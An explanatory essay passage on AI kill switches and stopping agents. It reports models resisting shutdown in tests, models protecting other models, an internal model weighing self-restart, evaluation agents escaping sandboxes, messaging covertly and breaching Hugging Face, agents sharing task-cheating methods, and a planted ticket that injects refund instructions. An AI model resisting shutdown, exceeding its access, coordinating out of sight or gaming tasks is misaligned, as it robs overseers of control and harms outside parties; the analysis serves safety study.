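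When the refund agent was paying everyone that Friday evening, a sensible order would have been to block payments at the gateway, then stop the program, then revoke the payment key. The shop could have left the computers on until somebody copied the log.

Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, argues that a stop function must be somewhere the agent cannot reach, such as the network path or the system that hands out credentials. He also explains that a kill switch can stop working unnoticed because it does nothing in normal operation, so a company may discover the fault only in an emergency. People notice a broken policy check within days because it runs at every step. Regular drills are the obvious remedy, provided that the people running them check the bank statement and the running processes as well as the screen.

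### Approval pauses that stop only one branch

Most developers get their stop functions from a framework, a ready-made program for running agents. Frameworks usually include approval gates, cancellation and time limits. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks in July 2026: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

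His basic tests used no AI model. Each was a tiny workflow with one stop feature and one action, and he decided in advance what would count as a failure. He then recorded whether the action happened when a person would reasonably expect it not to.

| Failure | Frameworks that failed | Frameworks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| An action on a parallel branch goes ahead during an approval pause, so a later refusal comes too late | All five that can ask for approval before an action | CrewAI asks for feedback only after a tool has run, so the test does not apply |
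| The agent repeats an earlier action when it resumes after approval | LangGraph, LangGraph.js | LlamaIndex, Microsoft, OpenAI (Khan did not test CrewAI) |
| An action takes effect after the user has cancelled the run | All six | None, though three of the Python frameworks cancelled cleanly when the tool was of a kind they could interrupt |
| An action takes effect after the framework has reported a timeout | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, Microsoft | LlamaIndex, OpenAI (CrewAI reports the timeout only once the action is complete) |

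Khan ranks the approval failure as the most serious because it defeats the purpose of asking for approval. Suppose the refund agent handles a coat return by starting two branches at the same time. The approval branch asks an employee to accept the return, and the payment branch sends the customer €180. The developer put a gate on accepting the return and assumed the pause would hold everything, including the payment. The times below are illustrative. The last column adds SoundGate, the external gate Khan built as a fix.

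| Time | Framework alone | With SoundGate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The agent starts both branches. | The agent starts both branches. |
| 0.1 s | The approval branch pauses. The payment branch sends €180 to the payment company. | The approval branch pauses. The payment branch submits the payment to SoundGate, which holds it. |
| 0.6 s | The payment company accepts the payment. | The payment is still waiting. |
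| 0.7 s | The request to accept the return appears on the employee's screen. | The return and the payment both appear on her screen. |
| 15.0 s | She sees from the photograph that the customer has worn the coat for weeks, and refuses. | She refuses both. |
| 15.1 s | The framework records the refusal, but the customer has the money. | SoundGate discards the payment and will refuse any later attempt to send it. |

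In the runs where the framework failed, no employee could have answered the request in time, because the action on the parallel branch was complete before the framework handed control back to anyone who could answer. Khan also sent a real web request from a parallel branch, and it reached its destination 512 milliseconds before his scripted refusal.

This happens because these frameworks run independent branches in parallel to save time, and a gate suspends only its own branch. To find the limits of the problem, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one gate. All 577 actions that shared a step with the gate ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps ran during the pause, nor did any of the 363 actions after the gate on its own branch.

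This suggests putting a gate directly in front of the payment and not relying on a gate elsewhere to hold it. The failure also looks partly like a misunderstanding, because LangGraph's documentation, as Khan quotes it, offers to "pause graph execution", which most readers would take to mean the whole run. Khan calls the behaviour a mismatch between what people expect and what the software does, and leaves it to the maintainers to decide whether it is a bug, though the distinction will matter little to an employee who has just refused a return.

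### How often the failure occurs

The approval failure occurs only when a model issues several tool calls at once. Khan gave models ten invented tasks, 100 times each, and counted how often they issued the call that would need approval together with a harmless one. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, combined the two in 14% of the runs in which it made the sensitive call, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. Llama 3.3 reached 8% through one provider and almost zero through another, so how a provider serves a model can matter as much as which model it is.

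He then connected four live models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to cause trouble. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action went ahead during the approval pause. This happened 133 times with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 and 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It never happened with a DeepSeek model, because that model never issued its calls together. On the same tasks with GPT-4o alone, the pause failed in 121 of 300 runs on LlamaIndex and 143 of 300 on LangGraph.js.

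The sensitive action leaked every time a model issued the calls together. Khan acknowledges that his set-up guaranteed this, because it always placed the approval on one branch and the sensitive action on another in those cases. He treats how often models issue the calls together as the uncertain quantity. The overall rate was 18%, but he chose tasks that tend to trigger the failure, so this figure doesn't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

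To study ordinary use, Khan turned to τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that other researchers wrote. GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. None of their 71 batches of calls containing a sensitive action also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o put two or more sensitive actions in the same batch, the more dangerous combination, in 9 of its 52 cases, while Claude never did. Khan concludes that the gap is mostly latent in everyday work. Public bug reports fit that conclusion, since he found 13 that directly describe failures of these kinds but none in which someone says an action went through while they were deciding.

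Models' tendency to act one step at a time offers only limited protection. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks with two independent actions, such as publishing software and notifying the team, it issued both at once in all 500 runs. Attackers can also trigger this behaviour. When Khan planted a customer's support ticket with an instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o responded with the dangerous combination in 95 of 100 runs, Claude in 7 and a Gemini model in none. A different model or a new default setting could make the failure common even if the approval gate is unchanged.

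### An external gate and the assumption behind it

Khan argues that a framework has three options. It can run branches one at a time whenever one of them needs approval, which is slower. It can let parallel actions through, as the tested frameworks do. Or it can send every action to a checkpoint that verifies whether anyone has approved it. A framework could include such a checkpoint, but Khan built his as a separate program so that it works with all six frameworks and doesn't depend on fixes to them.

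Before a tool acts, it submits the action to SoundGate with the name of the run and a key that identifies the action. SoundGate blocks the action if somebody has cancelled the run or rejected the action, or if it has already released an action with that key in the same run. If the action needs approval, SoundGate holds it until a decision arrives. Otherwise, it releases the action. The tool contacts the outside world only after the release. Harmless lookups don't go through SoundGate, so the agent can keep reading while a payment waits for approval.

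When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate in place, no action got through during a pause. He proved that a model of the gate's logic follows the safety rules, then ran that model alongside the actual program for 12 million operations without a mismatch. The checking also exposed two bugs that ordinary tests had missed, one of which could release the same action twice.

SoundGate adds little delay. In twenty simulated retail conversations, it added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each action that changed something, and it released all twenty of those actions. The conversations took more than half a minute. A version that saves each decision to disk before answering, so that a crash cannot erase it, takes roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds.

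The guarantee holds only if every action with an outside effect passes through the gate, an assumption Khan calls complete mediation. If a developer connects a new payment tool directly to the bank, SoundGate can't detect or stop the tool's payments. The code that connects a tool to the gate is 22 lines of Python, but finding every tool that needs it in a large company's software could take far longer than writing it.

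Khan proposes having the operating system enforce the rule. On Linux, an administrator can block a tool from reaching any network address except the gate's. The forgotten payment tool then fails with an error the first time it runs, which is inconvenient but makes the mistake visible. Tools that act through shared files or memory need separate restrictions. The network block seems worth the trouble for a shop whose agent can move money, because without it the guarantee depends on developers never forgetting a tool.

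### Automatic triggers

A held payment waits indefinitely if the employee goes home without answering. Khan therefore tested a timer that rejects a held action after a set time, which was half a second in the test. A later approval could not reverse the rejection. If the timer crashes, the action stays on hold, and if SoundGate is unreachable, the tool refuses to act. Engineers call this failing closed, which means that the action is blocked if the control fails.

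The tests showed that time limits inside the frameworks are less dependable, because a framework can report that time is up while the tool keeps running. The OpenAI framework avoids this by rejecting time limits on tools it can't interrupt. Temporal, a system for running long business processes that Khan tested for comparison, passes on a cancellation only if the tool regularly signals that it is still working. A tool that sent these signals stopped when he cancelled it, while an otherwise identical tool that didn't send them completed its action.

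Other triggers stop the system when it behaves unusually. The shop could halt its agent whenever refunds in an hour exceed three times the normal number, which would probably have ended the Friday evening payments within the hour. Bainbridge wanted designers to automate simple, inexpensive shutdowns like this one.

Triggers become riskier when they choose between several responses. Cruise ranked its cars' faults in five levels. A car could finish its shift at the lowest level, pulled over at the middle one, and stopped quickly in its lane at the highest. Its collision software also chose between responses, and on 2 October it picked the wrong one because it had located the pedestrian incorrectly. A graded scheme avoids unnecessary emergency stops, but it depends on correct classification. When the classification is uncertain, the default should be the response that would do the least harm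 if it were wrong.

### How much to stop

SoundGate can hold a single action or refuse everything from one run. Withdrawing a credential stops every agent that uses it. A narrow stop causes less disruption, so people may be readier to use it, but it leaves the same fault active elsewhere. After the crash in San Francisco, Cruise left the rest of its fleet on the road, and its chief executive described the event as extremely rare. Koopman criticises that decision and recommends halting a whole fleet after a major accident. The argument for a wide stop was strong because every car had the same collision software. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

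A less obvious drawback of a narrow stop is that, while SoundGate holds one payment, the agent's other branches continue to read and plan, possibly using information that the pending decision will change. SoundGate would still hold any payment from such a plan, but the employee might approve it without realising that the plan relied on outdated information.

### Undoing half-finished work

Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. tianpan.co argues that a stop message is misleading unless it lists the actions already taken. A returns department, for example, would find "stopped after 14 refunds, two unconfirmed" far more useful than "stopped".

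Restarting a stopped system can repeat actions it has already taken, so the refund agent might pay the customer again on Monday. LangGraph is prone to this because it resumes an interrupted step from the beginning. Temporal avoids it by recording each completed step, but it still let a parallel action run during an approval pause.

SoundGate relies on the key to recognise repeated attempts. If the key consists of the word "refund" and the order number, and the agent resumes the same run, the gate refuses the second attempt. If the software generates a new key for each attempt, the gate can't catch the repeat. If two different refunds share a key, the gate refuses the second one, but somebody will at least notice the error. A less visible failure occurs if the agent crashes after SoundGate has released a payment but before the tool has sent it. The gate will then refuse the retry and the customer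 will get nothing, so somebody has to compare the gate's records with the bank's.

Stopping an action that has several stages can leave it half done. For example, if a shop reserves money on a customer's card and the stop comes before it collects the payment, the money stays reserved. SoundGate can block the collection but doesn't cancel the reservation, so the developer has to write a separate step to cancel it, which engineers call compensation. No such step can undo an email that has been sent. For actions with several stages, Khan advises requiring approval before the stage that can't be undone.

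## Could an AI system have reason to resist being switched off?

The previous section covered failures caused by software faults, but a capable agent might also work against a stop, because a system that pursues a goal usually achieves less of it once it is off. The refund agent closes no more cases after an employee halts it. If it can foresee this and can affect whether the halt happens, staying on becomes a step towards closing cases. The system doesn't have to fear death for this to apply. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate step.

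The argument doesn't apply to every system. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that has no information that people can shut it down and no way to stop them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a system can have several goals. If one of them is to respect what people want, ignoring a stop may set back the system's goals more than it advances them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the related objection to mathematical versions of the argument that what is true of most possible goals is weak evidence of how a particular system will behave. Whether a system has reason to resist therefore depends largely on whether designers can give it a reason to accept a stop.

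### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, argued that uncertainty can supply that reason. Their model has a robot and a person. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. It tries to maximise the action's value to the person, U, but doesn't know what U is. Its incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

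Here E is the average over the robot's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. The first term is the value of deferring, and the second is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is higher. Deferring is better when Δ is positive.

Suppose the refund agent sees hundreds of parcels marked missing and considers refunding everyone. This is worth +10 to the shop if the parcels are lost and −20 if the courier's data feed is broken. The agent assigns these cases probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, while switching off is worth 0. An employee who always knows the truth would approve the refunds only if the parcels are lost, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

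If she errs with probability e, she blocks some good refunds and approves some bad ones. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e, which falls below 0 once e passes 3/7, or about 43%. At that point the agent does best to switch itself off, which is harmless. An agent that already expects the action to be good behaves differently:

| Agent's belief that the refunds are right | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect employee | Error rate at which deferring stops paying | What the agent does beyond that rate |
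|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | Acts without asking |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts without asking |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% | Acts without asking |

A system that is certain of its goal gains nothing by deferring to a person, because the person's answer gives it no new information. If it is sure that the refunds are worth +10, asking an employee who never makes mistakes also yields 10, and asking a less reliable one yields less.

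For waiting to benefit the system, the stop must also depend on the action's value. If stops came at random, like power cuts, the system would never do better by waiting than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off. Deferring is not always desirable either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error.

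### Bugs and misleading answers

The robot in the game doesn't know what the person values, but its model of the possibilities is correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when that model contains a bug. In the paper's example, a safe action is worth 1 to the person, and a risky one is worth either +2 or −50, with equal probability. One system in ten has a sign error in its code and values the risky action at +2 or +54. Both values exceed 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says, even if ordered to shut down. The −50 outcome occurs in 5% of cases and takes 2.5 off the person's average result, more than all the other cases can add.

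Carey then hard-coded the system to obey shutdown orders. The person can now request the safe action and shut down any system that starts the risky one. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average, but it works only if the system can't avoid the situation where the order takes effect.

Rewarding the system for shutting down doesn't solve this. If the reward is large, even a system without the bug shuts down and does no work. A reward that exactly matches what the system expects from continuing should make it indifferent, but then any small benefit from avoiding the button is enough to make the system avoid it. Carey concludes that engineers should look for designs whose safety depends on one small module that they can verify. This also supports using stops that act outside the model.

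*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that an AI system can have reason not to defer to a human even without a bug. In one example, an AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman named Alice. It believes the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, while asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. Because asking adds so little, booking without asking becomes the better choice once more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading. Neth adds that some agents may not value information at all. For example, an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can have reason to refuse free information because it might be misleading.

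One reply is that a well-informed assistant should sometimes overrule a confused person. Neth accepts that this can be rational, but only if the assistant's initial beliefs are reasonable. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers the need to specify human goals correctly, but specifying the right initial beliefs is presumably just as hard. This seems a serious problem for anyone who wants a guarantee, but less serious for a shop that only wants its agent to ask more often.

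### The shutdown theorems

Thornley asks more generally whether an agent can be competent at its work and also leave its shutdown button alone. He assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are consistent, that it thinks at least one step ahead, and that it doesn't mind the act of tampering with the button. Under those conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers shutdown will try to cause it.

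Thornley shows that useful agents rarely lack a preference about being shut down. Consider an agent that discovers between zero and five facts, in either a short run or a long one, and always prefers more facts in a run of a given length. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long run, it must prefer four facts in a long run to three in a short one, and so has a reason to avoid an early shutdown. It can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run. Thornley also proves that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to control the shutdown button later.

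The result about the 36 pairs assumes that the agent can rank any two outcomes or treat them as exactly equal. Thornley proposes removing this ability for runs of different lengths. The agent would still prefer five facts to four between runs of the same length, but it would never prefer a long run to a short one. It would therefore have no reason to give anything up to stay on. Researchers train such agents by reducing the reward when an agent keeps choosing the same run length, so that it learns to choose between lengths at random.

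Thorstad describes a 2026 experiment by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents this way to collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents learned to be almost neutral about run length and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had. But neutrality can make an agent miss coins it could have collected by extending the run. In one of Thorstad's examples, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins, while a neutral agent does so only about half the time, even if the longer run offers a thousand coins. The loss should be small for a refund agent whose hours the shop decides, but it could be large for a robot that has to recharge its own battery.

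Thorstad also doubts that the theorems show much about catastrophic risk, because they describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the street, but drops it when told to. An agent may likewise prefer to continue and still prefer to stop once someone asks, especially since the request suggests that something is wrong. This may explain why many agents stop when asked, but Thornley wants an assurance that they always will, and answers that developers can't yet be confident of having trained a sufficiently strong and general aversion to tampering with the button.

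### Safe interruptibility

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) distinguishes the off-switch game, which changes the interaction between person and machine, from safe interruptibility, which changes the learning rule. Orseau and Armstrong introduced safe interruptibility in 2016 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A learner is safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do, so it doesn't learn to avoid or seek them.

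Whether a method has this property depends on how it counts interruptions. Suppose the refund agent receives a reward of 10 for completing an overseas case and 6 for a domestic one. An employee halts half of the overseas cases after the agent has opened them, and the agent receives no reward for a halted case.

- Q-learning values opening a case by the best action available next, whatever happens next in practice. With enough experience of uninterrupted cases, it values an overseas case at 10 and keeps choosing it.
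- Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, including a forced stop. It values an overseas case at about 5 and learns to prefer domestic ones.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa can be made so with a simple change. They also showed that even an idealised learner with unlimited computing power can be safely interruptible. The learning process behind Sarsa's seemingly harmless preference for domestic cases could also reward an agent for making itself harder to stop.

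Safe interruptibility prevents a system from learning to resist interruptions by experiencing them. It doesn't help with a system that already understands what a stop is and plans around it. Many training methods for language models update the model based on the steps it actually took, so they probably aren't safely interruptible by default.

### How often language models fail to stop

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. The models were solving maths problems when they learned that asking for the next one would shut them down. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs when nobody had told them to allow the shutdown.

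An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate of interference to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Giving the instruction priority over "literally any other instruction" lowered Grok 4's rate to 2%. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Even with an explicit instruction not to interfere, the highest rate was 97%.

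A newer test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), uses more realistic work. The researchers inserted requests to stop into recorded coding sessions and gave seven models a way to check whether the operator had signed them. Models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of 63,000 trials, depending on the set of tasks. The researchers also sent unsigned requests and planted fake ones in files that the models read. The table gives the results for the set of tasks done in a computer terminal.

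| Model | Failed to stop when it could check the signature | Failed to stop when it could not | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

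A model may be right to ignore an unsigned stop request, because otherwise anyone who can put text in front of it could halt it. Fable 5 ignored almost every planted request and also many genuine ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed both. When models could check a signature, most of these failures disappeared.

Wording also affected the results here. Among the unsigned requests, a warning that the model had nearly used up its computing budget failed most often, although it told the model to stop at once. It failed in 31.1% of the terminal tasks, compared with 3.1% for an emergency halt from a human overseer. Some models treated the budget warning as a deadline, and Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

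Biyani and colleagues recorded only how a model replied to a request, so a model that had persuaded its operator never to send one would have passed their test.

### Self-preservation or confused instructions?

Researchers at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that models resisted shutdown in the maths test because they had conflicting instructions, both to finish the problems and to allow shutdown. Thorstad reports that three models complied fully once the instructions made the priority clear and explained how to shut down. They also complied when they learned that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad adds that the maths test is a single task that involves no serious harm, and that most of the resistance remaining after clearer instructions came from one model.

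Schlatter and colleagues' title attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks, and they don't claim to have found a survival instinct either. Biyani and colleagues found some support for the incomplete-task explanation. In the terminal tasks, the model's stated reason was that the task came first in 22% of the failures, and doubt that the request was genuine in 39%. In recorded sessions with real developers, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed the signature, so doubt about who sent the request can't explain them all. But some of those models agreed to stop and then chose the option to postpone, which looks more like confusion. A model's stated reason may also differ from the real cause.

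Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) covers a study whose results are harder to explain by conflicting instructions. Models acted to prevent other models from being shut down, and the researcher Dawn Song said that her team's prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task. By contrast, a Google DeepMind team found that self-preserving behaviour almost vanished when prompts left out such language.

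The evidence that AI systems have a general drive to survive is weak, but an unfinished task is enough to give a system a reason to resist being switched off. A clear instruction to allow shutdown usually removes the problem, but someone has to think to include it.

### Training models to accept a stop

Developers now try to build this priority into the model. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, bars them from pursuing self-preservation or shutdown avoidance as goals in themselves. It also ranks instructions by who gives them, and a later instruction normally replaces an earlier one from the same source. A model that follows the spec should therefore stop partway through a task if the person who assigned it says to.

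Thorstad doubts the theorems but supports exposing models to many shutdown requests during training. The planted requests suggest that this training should also include fake requests and a way to check who sent each one. Otherwise, teaching a model to stop more readily may also make it easier for an outsider to stop.

A model that complies with stop orders might still prepare for a shutdown if it learns of one in advance. According to IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, an internal OpenAI model read in a staff chat that a system update would shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart, dropped the idea, and instead wrote handover notes and warned the researcher it was assisting. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not consider this misaligned, but said that models preparing for a shutdown could make other incidents more serious.

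## Do people press stop in time when something goes wrong?

A stop function does nothing until somebody decides to use it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had staff on call, working alarms and full control over its own tests, but its agents still broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later published a timeline, much of it exact to the minute, so outsiders can follow each decision to stop or carry on.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. They worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). OpenAI had not given them open internet access or permission to contact each other, but they reached the internet and left each other messages in an internal service that supplied software packages. Similar messages had appeared during training in May. The table is based on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

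| Date | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team had seen an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | No stop |
| 27 June | A security tool had detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | The package service had crashed, and somebody had gained administrator rights over it | Took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
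| 7 July | The service was running again with the known flaw blocked | Resumed the evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Nothing yet about the break-in at Hugging Face | No stop |
| 19 July | A security tool had reported unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to Hugging Face | Blocked the evaluation from starting again |
| 23 July | The main culprit was an experimental model for internal use | Reported all work with that family of models shut down |
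| 25 July | The investigation was continuing | Stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | Another version from the same family had turned up | Shut it down |

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and created a new administrator account. Stopping the runs left the agents' changes in place, so over the next few hours staff deleted 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages.

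### Why nobody stopped the evaluation sooner

The alarm on 27 June was ambiguous. Scanning a company's network usually suggests an intruder, but ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so some scanning may have looked normal. The responders advised against a stop even though they had discovered that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why. The responders may have considered the alarm explained once they had traced it to a legitimate test.

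It is also unclear who could have made a different decision. OpenAI now plans to "clarify decision rights" for pausing work and for approving a restart, which suggests that staff were unsure about both. The company adds that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. In this case, the intrusion came from the company's own test rather than from the kind of outside intruder a security team looks for.

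Warnings about the message board also didn't reach the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July. One team had seen an agent use the board in May, and the responders of 27 June had identified it, but OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point", according to WIRED.

The leaders therefore attributed the outage to a compromised service, repaired it and restarted the tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem. The repair happened to erase the message board, but agents had built a new one by 8 July, a day after the tests resumed. OpenAI had stopped the tests in time to prevent the break-in, but then restarted them without knowing what had gone wrong.

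OpenAI doesn't say whether the cost of halting work influenced anyone on 27 June. Pausing one evaluation would probably have cost little compared with what followed. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for the investigation alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million. But a company bears the whole cost of pausing a test, while outsiders such as Hugging Face bear part of the harm if it delays. This is an argument for outside pressure, such as the shutdown orders in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

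California has sued OpenAI, accusing it of failing to stop its agents and of deceiving the public (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem that "every major AI lab" faces (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

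OpenAI has become somewhat more critical of its own response. Its technical report acknowledges that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have".

### The 30-minute rules

In August, OpenAI announced rules that require staff to have a reason for letting an evaluation continue after a serious alarm, whereas on 27 June they had needed a reason to stop the evaluation.

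OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring behind the rules. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its written reasoning. The procedure then works as follows:

1. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces the activity.
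2. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour.
3. If those teams cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
4. If nobody responds to the page within a short time, software will end the evaluation. OpenAI is still building this part and hasn't said how long the software will wait.

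The monitoring is mandatory for reinforcement learning and evaluations when they involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the more capable Astra class, it covers all tool use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work uses.

The procedure allows up to an hour between detecting a problem and pausing, on top of the time the monitors take to detect it. For the 19 July alert, it would have required a pause by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. Staff would still have needed to know what to pause. The alert was about odd use of credentials, and they connected it to ExploitGym only later. OpenAI is developing tools that can halt evaluations by type of work, agent or test, which should help once someone has made that connection.

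The rule might not have changed the decision of 27 June. The responders could explain the alarm, and they could have called it false because the activity came from an approved test. A written list of forbidden acts would leave less to their judgement. OpenAI says it is developing triggers for such acts, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes the pause as a requirement, but OpenAI's own wording, that teams "are expected to pause", is softer. A tired engineer could read it as permission to wait a little longer. Automatic termination would remove that discretion, and little would be lost because an evaluation can usually be run again.

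### Would OpenAI's present monitoring have prevented the breach?

OpenAI claims its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers came early on 11 July. By then the agents had been on the internet for three days and had taken over an application at another cloud company, so a monitor would have had plenty of activity to detect. OpenAI's monitors at the time did not run on these evaluations.

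However, the evidence for the claim is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI tested its monitors on records of the incident after improving their ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved, so they should be expected to detect it. It is unclear to what extent the monitors now in use include these improvements. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate for the test, so we can't tell whether the monitors can distinguish this incident from an ordinary hacking evaluation.

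A second incident could provide a fairer test. In May, OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki for programmers to share ways of cheating on tasks. The Next Web reports that no automated monitoring caught them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, adds that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. The incident happened before OpenAI expanded its monitoring, so it doesn't refute the claim. But if OpenAI ran the new monitors on the wiki records without adjusting them first, the result would be better evidence of how they handle an unfamiliar case.

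Monitoring that relies on written reasoning is also limited because the reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's actual goals (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

OpenAI is probably right that somebody would have received a page, but it is much less certain that this person would have stopped the evaluation. Staff had already received one alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and another on 5 July. They had enough warning time, so the rule about pausing seems more valuable than the extra day.

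### The two-week training pause

Right after the incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet through tools. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

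OpenAI has given more than one reason for the pause. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast on 28 July that the attack had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). In August, the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It also pointed to Astra, an unreleased model whose hacking abilities might have reached the critical level, at which OpenAI's policy called for a pause. But OpenAI reached that conclusion about Astra on 7 August, ten days after Altman's remark, so the attack probably prompted at least the first pause.

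The restart was more careful than the one on 7 July. OpenAI reviewed each type of work separately and moved it to more secure systems before letting it resume. It also did smaller training runs to look for evidence of safe behaviour before committing to the largest one.

OpenAI also suspended internal use of a model because of the model's own behavior, while it built new safeguards. According to OpenAI, the model was persistent and often looked for ways to act outside its sandbox where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi praises the suspension but doubts that monitoring can contain such models for long.

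Anthropic did not announce a similar pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevent the behaviour that might require one. But after the attack, both Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

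People can also fail to stop a system even when they immediately see that something is wrong. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to the stock market. The market regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed that morning's events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

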